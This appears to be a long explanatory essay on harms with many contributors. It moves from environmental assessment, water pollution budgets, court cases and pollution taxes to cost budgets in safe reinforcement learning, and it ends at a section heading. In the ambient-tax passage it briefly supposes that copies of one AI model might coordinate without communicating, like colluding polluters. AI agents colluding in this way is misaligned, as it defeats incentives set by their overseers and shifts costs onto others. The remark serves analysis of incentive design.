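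Another difficulty is that nobody knows the thresholds for most resources. The handbook's fallback is to compare the total with a regional or national goal, which people have to negotiate.

The choice of baseline can undermine the rest of the assessment. Many assessors treat all past damage as part of existing conditions, which makes the shifting baseline part of the official record. Counting past damage toward the total effect also causes problems. Charles Eccleston, a writer on environmental assessment, pointed out that if the total effect on a damaged place is already significant, no project there could count as insignificant, however small. He proposed asking instead whether a project would significantly change existing conditions.

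That solves the agency's problem but doesn't protect the lake. Suppose an agency ignores any project that raises the settled level by less than 10%. Once 11 farms are operating, a 12th would raise the level from 550 units to 600, or about 9%, and pass. Each later farm, including the 21st, which makes the lake toxic, would pass more easily because the same 50-unit increase is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

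### How well assessments perform

Agencies have a poor record of analyzing cumulative effects. The handbook reports a study by McCold and Holman (1995) of 89 environmental assessments that agencies had announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Only 18 contained an analysis of their own. Federal agencies were then writing about 45,000 of these short assessments a year, compared with about 450 full impact statements. An agency decides whether it needs a full statement by asking if the effects are significant, so a project that contributes a small share of a large harm is likely to get only the short review.

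American practice improved somewhat after the handbook came out. In Canada, where federal law had required cumulative assessment since 1995, Duinker and Greig (2006) concluded in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* that the usual practice was doing more harm than good. They objected mainly to assessing cumulative effects within reviews of single projects, because such reviews aim to get a project approved, developers know little about other companies' plans, and nobody has worked out how much the region can bear. They wanted governments to assess whole regions instead. Their paper is a critique by experienced practitioners and doesn't measure how often each fault occurs.

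Later studies of actual documents support much of it. In *The Contribution of Project Environmental Assessment to Assessing and Managing Cumulative Effects*, Noble, Liu and Hackett (2017) found that a series of hydroelectric assessments had not built up a picture of the combined change. Assessors had measured different things in different ways from one project to the next and passed on little baseline data, so nobody could add the results together.

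*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined ten assessments from British Columbia. The assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the things they evaluated. Whenever a project exceeded a threshold, they still called the effect insignificant. One reason they gave was that conditions had already passed the threshold before the project began.

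This research examines the quality of assessment documents and doesn't compare rivers or wildlife with and without assessments, so it can't measure how much damage even a weak assessment prevents. For example, the prospect of an assessment may lead a developer to drop a bad plan before anyone writes it up. But the studies show that a legal duty to consider combined effects is not enough if each assessor works alone and can decide afterwards which thresholds count.

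### A budget for the water

The US Clean Water Act takes a different approach to waters that are already polluted. When a river, lake or bay fails its quality standard, the Act requires a *total maximum daily load* (TMDL), which is the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. Regulators divide it up as follows:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

The wasteload allocations (WLA) go to sources that need a discharge permit, such as sewage plants. The load allocations (LA) cover diffuse sources, such as runoff from fields, along with natural background. MOS is a margin of safety.

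The invented lake loses 2% of its pollutant a day, so at the toxic level of 1,000 units it would lose 20 units a day, which is the most it can take in without the stock rising further. A safety margin of 2 units leaves 18 to share among the 25 farms, or 0.72 each, and the stock would settle at 900. An inspector can then check one farm on one day against the 0.72 limit without knowing anything about the other 24, because the budget already accounts for them. A per-step signal can enforce a limit like this if the budget is right and covers every source.

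A well-known example is the Chesapeake Bay, where nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae that use up the water's oxygen when they decay. In December 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) capped the nitrogen reaching the Bay from its watershed at 185.9 million pounds a year, about 25% below the 2009 level. It divided the total among six states and the District of Columbia.

| Jurisdiction | Nitrogen allowed (million pounds a year) |
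|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 73.93 |
| Virginia | 53.42 |
| Maryland | 39.09 |
| New York | 8.77 |
| West Virginia | 5.45 |
| Delaware | 2.95 |
| District of Columbia | 2.32 |

The EPA set aside another 15.7 million pounds for nitrogen that falls from the air directly onto tidal water. It used computer models to estimate how much a pound of nitrogen from each river basin harmed the Bay, and asked for larger cuts from the basins where each pound did more harm. Farm and building groups sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2015.

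Under the budget, the states were supposed to have all the necessary measures in place by 2025, but they missed that deadline for nitrogen. Agriculture is the largest source, and the Act doesn't require permits for most farm runoff, so regulators can hold a sewage plant to its share much more easily than a farm. Some nitrogen also spends decades in groundwater before it reaches the Bay, so even complete success on land would take a long time to show up in the water. Still, everyone knows the total, so a shortfall is easier to see than it would be in thousands of separate project reviews.

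### Blueberry River

A court considered the consequences of having no such limit in north-eastern British Columbia. The Blueberry River First Nations are party to Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement in which the Crown promised that Indigenous people could continue to hunt, fish and trap. The treaty also lets the government "take up" land from time to time for purposes such as mining and logging. Provincial officials used this power for decades to approve wells, pipelines, roads and timber cutting one at a time.

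In 2015 the Blueberry River people asked a judge to stop the sale of 15 timber licences. He refused, partly because he thought a court shouldn't settle such a dispute project by project.

Their wider case, *Yahey v. British Columbia*, went to trial, and Justice Emily Burke ruled in their favour in June 2021. By 2018, 85% of the territory at issue lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. Burke held that a significant reduction in the Blueberry River people's ability to hunt, fish and trap was enough to infringe the treaty, rejecting the province's argument that they must have no meaningful ability left. She found that the projects had together caused such a reduction, and she did not have to find any particular permit unlawful. She also found that the province had no adequate way of assessing and managing the combined effects on treaty rights.

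Burke declared that the province had breached the treaty and could not keep authorising activities that added to the infringement. She suspended this ban for six months and told the two sides to negotiate enforceable ways of managing cumulative effects. The province did not appeal. Under an agreement signed in January 2023, it promised a fund of 200 million Canadian dollars to restore the land. After decades of approving projects separately, it also accepted a cap of 750 hectares a year on the oil and gas industry's total new disturbance in the area.

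### The US rules disappear

American law has been moving the other way. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality repealed its definition of cumulative impact. Under the new text, in *Definitions* (2021), agencies were generally to ignore effects that were remote in time or place, or that came at the end of a long causal chain. It also excluded any effect that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". In a lake with 25 farms, that exclusion would clear all of them, since no single farm determines whether the water turns toxic.

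The Council restored the old definition in April 2022, under President Biden, and kept it in a broader revision in 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that the Council had relied on for its authority to bind other agencies. The Council removed all its NEPA rules in April 2025 and made the removal final on 8 January 2026, citing the loss of that order (Federal Register, 2026). Each agency now writes its own procedures under the Act.

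The Supreme Court had meanwhile decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, on 29 May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would connect the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. As Behimer and Courchesne explain in *NEPA Without CEQ*, the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had declined to analyse the extra drilling the line might encourage or the refining of the oil at the other end. A lower court found the review inadequate. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

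Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that NEPA does not require an agency to evaluate the effects of a separate project, even when those effects are foreseeable. It also required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of its review. Agencies may still study other projects.

The Interior Department, which manages about a fifth of the country's land, put this into practice in February 2026. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moves most of the Department's procedures into a handbook that is easier to change. Under the handbook, bureaus "may, but are not required to" analyse effects from projects that are separate in time or place, or that lie outside their authority. The Department calls the distinction between direct, indirect and cumulative effects artificial, and denies that dropping it changes what the Act requires.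 In its view, even the 1978 definition was about the incremental impact of the agency's own action.

Agencies use *categorical exclusions* to exempt many routine activities, such as trail maintenance, from detailed review. A list of extraordinary circumstances can block an exemption, and in a smaller change, the Department deleted the word "cumulative" from one item on that list. Its bureaus may now also approve a large project by finding a separate exclusion for each part. They must still check the whole project for extraordinary circumstances, which prevents it from automatically counting as harmless when each part does.

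Guidance the Council issued in April 2026 weakens another safeguard. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, agencies may now cite their past assessments as evidence that a type of activity is normally harmless. The earlier guidance required them to use monitoring to check whether the predictions in those assessments had come true.

### Delay, speculation and authority

One argument for a narrower review is that the current process causes delay. Kavanaugh wrote that a modest procedural requirement had become a roadblock, and that fear of lawsuits was leading agencies to write longer statements and take more time over them. Lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, likewise argue that lower courts had turned a procedural law into one that was often fatal to projects. The Council calculated in 2020 that impact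 statements completed from 2010 to 2018 had taken four and a half years on average. That figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much of the time was spent on cumulative effects. Congress has since set a limit of two years for impact statements and one year for the shorter assessments.

Supporters of narrowing also object that any estimate of the refineries' pollution would have been partly guesswork, because the railway board couldn't know which refineries would take the oil. Finally, they point out that the board doesn't regulate drilling or refining. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not all of the majority's reasoning, thought an agency needs to study an effect only if it could act on what it learned.

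Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, replies that the Court has replaced a question about causes with one about jurisdiction. The old definition covered other actions no matter which agency or person took them. If each agency need consider only effects within its own authority, dividing authority among agencies has the same effect as splitting a project to avoid review. Paterson's main example is the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried crude oil from Canada's tar sands. A 2014 impact statement considered the pipeline's greenhouse gas emissions together with those of another pipeline, and estimated that tar sands crude causes about 17% more emissions per barrel over its life cycle than average US crude. The State Department could now leave that analysis out. Lower courts are already applying the decision. One federal appeals court no longer requires an estimate of the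 emissions from burning the gas that a pipeline delivers.

Behimer and Courchesne criticise the Court for relying on a 1983 case about storing nuclear waste. The justices in that case had deferred to predictions "at the frontiers of science", and the Court applied the same deference to much more ordinary judgements. In *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, Lazarus (2025) fears that the decision is part of a wider unravelling of environmental law.

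The arguments from speculation and authority are much stronger for a railway and distant refineries than for many similar projects on one lake. The other farms on the lake already exist, and anyone can measure the stock. An official who can refuse a permit to the 21st farm can use a count of the other 20 in that decision without having any power over them, so the count would pass Sotomayor's test. The official also needs that count to work out the new farm's own effect.

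Delay is a drawback of reviewing combined effects, but ignoring them can also cause delay. After *Yahey*, British Columbia spent a year and a half negotiating new rules for an industry that already had its permits. Once a budget exists, it may be quicker than either kind of review, since a new source only has to show that it fits within the budget. The Clean Water Act's budgets do not depend on NEPA, so the recent changes leave them in place. However, they cover only water pollution, and only where regulators have set them.

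## Pricing and dividing a harm with many contributors

A budget for the lake requires someone to decide how much each farm may release. A regulator can instead charge for each unit of pollution and let the farmers decide how much to release. Economists have worked out how to set such a charge when pollution accumulates, and a designer can use the same calculation to score a single action by an AI agent.

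An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. When runoff from a farm pollutes a lake, the farmer earns money from the crops while everyone who uses the lake bears the harm. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that taxes could correct externalities like this one. In the standard version, the tax on each unit of the harmful activity equals the harm that one more unit does to others.

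Suppose each unit does $34 of harm and is taxed at that amount. A farmer who can filter out a unit for $20 will do so to avoid the tax, which leaves society $14 better off. A farmer whose filter would cost $50 a unit will pay the tax and keep releasing. That is also the right result, because the filter would cost more than the harm it prevented. The regulator doesn't need to know what filters cost on any particular farm.

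### One unit in a draining lake

To see where a figure like $34 comes from, set the toxic threshold aside for now and assume that each unit does damage c on every day it stays in the lake. The *shadow price* p is the change in total future harm caused by releasing one more unit today. The unit does c of damage on the day of its release. By the next day 98% of it remains, and that remainder does the same harm per unit from then on, discounted by γ. So

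p = c + 0.98γp

which gives

p = c / (1 − 0.98γ)

At a daily discount factor of 0.99, p is about 34c, or $34 if c is $1. The table shows how much of this harm two simpler signals would count.

| Discount factor | Shadow price | Counted on the day of release | Counted in a 30-day episode, for a unit released on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14c | 7% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 34c | 3% | 60% |
| 1 | 50c | 2% | 45% |

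A signal that covers only the day of release misses nearly all of the harm. Scoring the damage each day until the episode ends captures more of the harm from early releases, but a unit released on day 30 is still penalized only c, so the agent has a reason to save its releases for the end. Charging the full shadow price on release removes that incentive because the charge is the same every day. The designer would also have to charge for any runoff still stored in ponds when scoring stopped.

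The price is the same for every farm and doesn't depend on how full the lake is, because each unit does the same damage regardless of how many others are there. If the damage D(x) rises faster as the stock x grows, the price becomes

p(t) = D′(x(t)) + 0.98γ D′(x(t+1)) + (0.98γ)² D′(x(t+2)) + …

where D′ is the extra damage per day from one more unit. Setting the price now requires a forecast of the stock, and therefore of what every farm will release. Lee and Lyon (2001), in *The dynamic structure of optimal tax under environmental pollution*, studied this kind of problem for a resource that pollutes as people use it up. They showed that the shadow cost of the pollution stock follows the same path over time as a quantity that the mathematics of optimal planning already produces, called the costate variable. That path tells a regulator how large the tax should be at each date.

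### The price of carbon

Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*, derived a price of this kind for carbon dioxide. As a share of current world output Y, it is

p / Y = the expected sum, over all future periods j, of γ^j × θ × (1 − d(j))

Here θ is the fraction of output lost in each period for each extra unit of carbon in the air, and d(j) is the fraction of that unit that has left the air j periods after its release. If carbon left the air at the same rate as the pollutant leaves the lake, 1 − d(j) would be 0.98^j and the sum would be θ/(1 − 0.98γ), the same formula as for the lake.

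Much of the carbon released into the air moves into plants and oceans fairly quickly, but about 20% stays in the air for thousands of years. If a fifth of every unit in the lake never left, the shadow price at γ = 0.99 would rise from 34c to about 47c, and the permanent fifth would account for more than 40% of the new price.

That long tail makes the price very sensitive to the discount rate. At 1.5% a year, Golosov and colleagues put the best tax at $56.90 per ton of carbon, for a world output of $70 trillion a year. At 0.1%, a rate the economist Nicholas Stern had defended out of concern for future generations, the best tax is $496 per ton. Both figures are roughly double what earlier studies had recommended at the same rates.

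The damage θ is uncertain too. The formula uses only its expected value, so a small chance of catastrophe raises the tax now. The tax should change once people learn more. At the 1.5% rate, it would fall to $25.30 if the damage proved moderate and rise to $489 if it proved catastrophic, so a tax that is correct on today's evidence could turn out to be far too low.

The formula leaves out future output, population and technology. A richer world loses more dollars to each unit of carbon, but an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and under the paper's assumptions these two effects cancel exactly. Those assumptions include a constant saving rate, a logarithmic relation between consumption and well-being, and that each extra unit of carbon destroys the same percentage of output however much is already in the air. The last assumption rules out a threshold, which is the case where a single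 price works worst.

### Prices and quantities

If the threshold of 1,000 units is restored and 25 farms are releasing, no single unit affects when the lake turns toxic. Under a tax equal to the harm from one more unit, the farms would therefore pay nothing while they ruined the lake.

The regulator could instead look for a tax that keeps the stock below 1,000. Suppose a filter that stops all of a farm's runoff costs $300 a day. At a tax of $299 a unit, all 25 farmers pay the tax and the lake turns toxic on day 80. At $301, all 25 install filters, although 20 of them could have kept releasing runoff safely. No tax gets exactly five farmers to stop, but issuing 20 permits does, and if the farmers can trade permits, the regulator doesn't have to choose the five. The example is extreme because the farms are identical, but copies of one AI model would often behave like these farms, since they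 are likely to respond to the same price in the same way.

Real farms differ, so their total runoff would fall gradually as the tax rose. The regulator's difficulty is then not knowing what filters cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared a tax with a cap under this kind of uncertainty. Let k measure how quickly the cost of preventing another unit rises as farms prevent more, and let b measure how quickly the benefit of preventing another unit falls. If the regulator's estimate of the cost has an error with variance σ², the expected advantage of the tax is

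σ²(k − b) / (2k²)

Suppose filters turn out to be more expensive than the regulator thought. Farmers then prevent too little pollution under a tax, while under a cap they prevent the planned amount, which is now too much given the cost. If damage rises smoothly, b is small and a few extra units do little harm, so the tax is better. Near a threshold, b is large because a few extra units can cause much more harm, so the cap is better. The formula treats both curves as straight lines near the target, so it can't measure the effect of a sudden jump in harm, but it does identify the safer instrument.

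The comparison also depends on the length of the period. One year's emissions add little to the carbon already in the air, so b is small over a year, which is why many economists prefer a carbon tax to an annual cap. The argument is weaker over a century, when emissions could push the climate past a threshold.

A fixed price per action therefore suits harms that grow steadily, while a budget suits harms that rise sharply past a threshold. A designer can also learn the price by raising it whenever total cost exceeds the budget, as many safe reinforcement learning algorithms do.

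### When only the total is visible

Taxes and permits both require someone to measure each farm's releases. But runoff often seeps through the soil, so an inspector may be able to measure only the total pollution in the lake.

Splitting the bill for the damage among the farmers doesn't give them all enough reason to prevent it. If one more unit does $34 of harm and the 25 farmers split the bill equally, each pays $1.36 for a unit from their own farm. None of them will spend $10 to prevent it, although the lake's users would gain $34. Unequal shares don't help, because they must add up to the whole bill. If one farmer pays the full $34 for a unit, the others pay nothing for it. More generally, Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no rule that divides a team's result exactly among its members can lead self-interested members to make the best choices when nobody can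 observe what each one did.

His solution is to let an outsider collect more than the cost of the damage. For example, every farmer could pay a large fine if pollution in the lake exceeds a set level. A farmer who expects the others to comply has a strong reason to comply. But a farmer who expects most of the others to ignore the limit expects to pay the fine anyway, and so gains nothing by complying.

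Kathleen Segerson adapted the idea to pollution in 1988. Under an *ambient tax*, each farmer's bill depends on the measured level of pollution, x, and a target, x*:

bill = τ(x − x*), plus a fixed penalty K if x is above x*

If x is below the target, the bill is negative and the farmer receives a subsidy. Let τ be $1 per unit per day and the target 900 units. On day 80, with about 1,002 units in the lake, each farmer owes $102 plus any fixed penalty. A farmer who had released one unit less that day would have saved $1 immediately, 98 cents the next day, and so on, for a discounted total of $34. Every farmer therefore faces the full shadow price, and nobody has to calculate that price or measure any single farm's runoff.

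The scheme has serious drawbacks. Together the farmers owe $2,550 for one day on which the excess pollution did $102 of damage. A careful farmer also has to pay when a neighbour is careless or the month is dry. The incentive depends on farmers expecting to be there when the later bills arrive, so an AI agent trained in thirty-day episodes would again ignore most of the harm from what it releases late in an episode.

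Collusion is another problem. If the 25 farmers agree to each cut one unit, each saves 25 × $34 = $850. They will then make cuts that cost $800 a unit to prevent $34 of harm, and once the total is below the target, the regulator subsidizes these cuts. Dividing the tax rate by 25 would correct the incentive for farmers who collude, but the rate would be far too low for those who don't. Agents that are copies of one model might coordinate like this without communicating, if each predicts that the others will make the same choice.

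Economists have tested ambient taxes in laboratory games, in which players earn more by polluting more but pay a tax that depends on the group's total. John Spraggon (2002) found that groups came close to the target, but players chose very different amounts, so the reductions cost more than necessary. In a 2005 experiment by François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas, a tax on pollution above the target worked well, but adding a subsidy for pollution below it left players worse off than no regulation. When Christian Vossler and colleagues (2006) let players talk first, groups facing a combined tax and subsidy tended to cut pollution well below the best level, as the theory of collusion predicts. Dropping the subsidy removes the reward for doing so. Players in these games are in small groups and can see how the total responds to their choices, which 10,000 farmers around a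 large bay could not do.

### Dividing the bill in court

Taxes and caps apply before a harm occurs. *Liability* makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying should encourage people to be careful. A court normally requires the injured person to show who caused the injury, which is often impossible when the harm appears long after its cause or has many contributors.

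The Supreme Court of California relaxed that requirement in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't show which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue a group of makers that had supplied a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, called *market-share liability*, each maker would pay its market share of the damages unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

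The rule charges each company roughly the right amount overall. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company had 10% of the market. That company probably caused about 100 of the injuries, a total loss of $100 million. Under the rule it pays each of the 1,000 women $100,000, which also comes to $100 million.

That reasoning depends on each injury having one cause and on every maker's pills being equally dangerous. Courts have seldom applied the rule to other products, which often vary in how dangerous they are. The lake doesn't meet the single-cause condition, because all 25 farms contributed to one harm. Dividing the damage by share of runoff would charge each farm for its average harm rather than its marginal harm.

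Steven Shavell set out the broader limits of liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it avoids the cost of supervising people who never harm anyone. It works badly when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might do, because losses beyond its assets give it no further reason to be careful. It also fails when the firm is unlikely to be sued. If damage of $1 million is spread over 100,000 people, each loses $10 and nobody will hire a lawyer. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, witnesses may have died, records may have disappeared and the firm may have closed. Shavell concluded that safety rules are better than liability for such harms, and gave pollution as an example.

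### A farmer in Peru

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt glaciers above his town. Meltwater was filling Lake Palcacocha, which could flood suddenly and destroy his house. RWE had produced about 0.38% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protective measures, roughly €17,000.

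The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided the case on 28 May 2025. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the judges accepted that a large emitter can, in principle, be liable under German property law for its share of a climate harm, even one in another country.

RWE had argued that its contribution was negligible. The court replied that when many parties contribute to a harm, the size of each contribution must be judged against the others, not by its percentage of the total. By that comparison RWE's emissions were substantial, since one study ranked it 42nd among the world's largest carbon producers. The judges also held that RWE could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its government permits did not oblige Lliuya to put up with a threat to his house.

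Lliuya still lost, because the judges considered the risk to his property too low to count as an imminent threat. Court-appointed experts estimated the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at 1%. Lliuya's side wanted to multiply that estimate by two to four to allow for mountainsides becoming less stable as the climate warms. The judges thought the experts had already accounted for warming, and said even the higher figure would not have been enough.

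The court was willing to charge RWE for 0.38% of a harm, but it treated a 1% chance of losing a house as no basis for any charge. A Pigouvian tax would charge 1% of the loss for that chance. Courts have a good reason to require a higher probability, since otherwise anyone facing a slight risk could sue, but the requirement leaves unlikely disasters to regulators. The ruling also helps only against contributors that are large compared with the rest, so it would do little about a harm with a million equally small contributors. Columbia Law School expects more suits of this kind, and four Indonesian islanders have already sued the Swiss cement company Holcim over its 0.42% share.

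### A small share of warming

The United States government has adopted the argument that failed in Hamm and applied it to a much larger source. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. A decision that pollutants meet this test is called an *endangerment finding*. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that it has two parts, one about the danger of the pollution and one about the vehicles' contribution to it. The EPA made this finding for greenhouse gases in 2009. On 12 February 2026 it withdrew the finding and repealed all the vehicle standards based on it.

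EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that Congress never authorised the agency to regulate vehicles to address global climate change and, separately, that the standards are futile because they can't have any material effect on it. In its final rule, EPA (2026) maintained that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have only a "de minimis" effect on temperature and sea level, meaning one too small for the law to take into account.

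The agency's own projections put those emissions at about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide in 2027. Eliminating them would reduce warming by about 0.037°C and sea-level rise by about 1.4 cm by 2100. The standards apply only to new vehicles, so the agency halved these figures to estimate what the standards could achieve. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) describes the agency's reasoning. The agency believes the 2009 finding should have been based on whether new American vehicles are dangerous on their own, and should also have considered the cost of regulating them. The finding was instead based on whether greenhouse gases from all sources are dangerous and whether vehicles add to them. The agency also considers the chain from exhaust to injury too long and uncertain, and expects the repeal to save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

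The main reply is based on the Act's wording. A source can contribute to a danger without being dangerous by itself, so judging vehicles in isolation makes the word "contribute" nearly redundant. Kranz and colleagues add that the Supreme Court addressed similar arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, called the contribution of American vehicles meaningful "by any standard", and rejected the assumption that a small step is useless because it is small.

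Another reply is to measure the emissions in different units. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim* notes that only four countries, including the United States, emit more carbon dioxide than American road vehicles do. It estimates that an extra 0.037°C would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented heat. It also multiplies the vehicles' projected 2027 emissions, 1.63 billion tons, by the agency's own 2023 estimate of the harm per ton, a shadow price of about $255, to get about $415 billion of damage from one year's emissions. If 4% of the total is too little to regulate, hardly any industry emits enough to matter, and a regulator can make any source look negligible by dividing it into smaller parts.

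The opponents' case has weaknesses too. As Columbia Law School concedes, the Court's remarks about small steps in 2007 concerned whether Massachusetts had the right to sue, which may involve a different test from the agency's duty to regulate. The $415 billion is the harm from all the vehicles' emissions, and the standards would prevent only part of it. The standards are worthwhile if the harm they prevent, calculated as the tons of emissions avoided times the harm per ton, exceeds their cost. Neither a temperature change of a few hundredths of a degree nor the vehicles' share of world emissions can show whether it does. The futility argument as the agency has put it therefore fails on the economics, because it never makes this comparison.

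EPA's argument about authority relies on the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to restrict climate rules for power plants. EPA also reads the 2007 decision as settling only that the Act does not exclude greenhouse gases altogether. A court could therefore uphold the repeal without deciding whether 4% is a small contribution.

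No court has yet ruled on the merits. Seventeen health and environmental organisations brought one of the first challenges to the repeal, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), and sixteen groups later asked the EPA to reconsider, disputing its claim of futility. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* lists a further challenge from Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. On 5 October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused young petitioners' request to suspend the repeal during the case. It also refused to pause the case while the agency considered the requests to reconsider, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The case was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission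 Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

On the same day in October, the Supreme Court heard a case about liability for the same kind of harm. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want fossil fuel companies to pay for local climate damage under state law. The companies, supported by the federal government, argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, blocks such claims. In 2011 the Court barred related claims under federal common law because the Act already gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to limit the emissions. Kranz and colleagues note that the government must now reconcile its support for the companies with its view that the Act gives the agency no such power over vehicles. If the government wins both cases, American drivers' emissions will face no federal limit, and local governments will find it much harder to recover the cost of the damage from the companies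 that sold the fuel.

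## Cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning usually combines a budget with a price. The designer decides how much total cost to allow, and the training algorithm looks for a price per unit of cost that keeps the agent within that limit. In a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of b, the agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1)]

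subject to E[c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T−1)] ≤ b

where c(t) is the safety cost at step t and E is the average over runs. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, a violation typically costs 1 for each step it lasts, and the usual budget is 25. The limit applies to the run as a whole, so no single step is forbidden.

### How training finds the price

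The *Lagrangian method* replaces the limit with a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent trains on r(t) − λc(t). After each batch of runs, the algorithm changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b))

Here Ĉ is the average total cost of the recent runs and η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose b is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. The agent ignores cost at first and its runs have an average cost of 65, so λ rises to 0.4. The agent now avoids costs that bring in less than 0.4 of reward per unit, and the average falls to 45. This is still above the budget, so λ rises to 0.6. If the agent then cuts cost too far and the average drops to 15, λ falls to 0.5. λ settles when the average cost equals the budget, or at 0 if the agent has no use for the whole budget.

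At that point λ measures how much more return the agent could earn with one more unit of budget, whereas the shadow price of pollution measured harm. The designer never has to say how much progress a collision is worth. Bowling and colleagues' result that no sum of step scores can express a cap still holds, but the Lagrangian method avoids this limit by changing the step score during training.

The same idea works for language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that replacing the limit on harmfulness with a penalty weighted by λ reduces the search over all possible policies to a search for one number, the best λ.

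### Safe on average

A limit on average cost permits rare disasters. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget. Rarer disasters can be worse. *BCPPO* (2026) points out that a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the rest meets a budget b whenever 0.05L ≤ b, so with a budget of 25, L can be as high as 500. The multiplier doesn't prevent this because it responds only to the average. In the lake, a limit of ten toxic days a year on average would allow 29 clean years followed by one with 286 toxic days.

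Researchers have proposed several stricter limits. The table shows how each applies to the policy with ten bad runs in 100, where C is the total cost of a run.

| Limit | Requirement | Result for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | 10, so it passes |
| Chance constraint | P(C > 25) ≤ δ | 10%, so it passes only if δ is at least 10% |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs ≤ 25 | 100, so it fails |
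| Almost-sure limit | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | 90%, so it fails |

A chance constraint limits how often the agent exceeds its budget but not by how much, so the ten bad runs could cost 1,000 each without changing the result. A CVaR constraint depends on the size of the excess. It is also stricter, because if the worst 10% of runs cost 25 or less on average, at most 10% of runs can cost more than 25.

Rare events are hard to measure during training because a batch of 100 runs will usually contain no example of something that happens once in 1,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) therefore puts an upper bound on the chance of exceeding the cost budget using only the mean and variance of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. This bound can be much higher than the true probability. For the policy in the table, the bound is 80% and the true probability is 10%.

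Tetteh and Fleming found that the problem is common in practice. They trained five standard algorithms on up to three tasks in which a robot must navigate around hazards, then tested each policy on 100 new runs. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the budget when cost was averaged over all runs. The one that stayed within it had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the return of the best policies.

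### Why the agent needs a running total

A stricter limit isn't enough if the agent can't tell how much cost it has already accumulated. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) describes a task with ten steps and two states. Each step in the second state costs 1, and the total may not exceed 5. The best plan is to stay in the second state for five steps and then leave. But an agent that observes only its current state can't distinguish its first step there from its sixth, so it has to guess when to leave. If it chose its state by coin toss at each step, its average cost would be exactly 5, but it would exceed the limit in about 38% of runs. Adding the accumulated cost to the state lets the agent tell when to leave, but increases the number of possible states from 2 to 20.

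A step counter would also work in this example, because the best plan is the same every time, but it wouldn't help if the cost so far could vary. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues imagine a robot with two routes to its goal. Both pass through a hazard, and they cross on the way. Either route is within the budget from start to finish, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing may exceed it. The robot therefore needs to know which route it took to the crossing, even when the limit applies only to average cost.

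### Sauté RL

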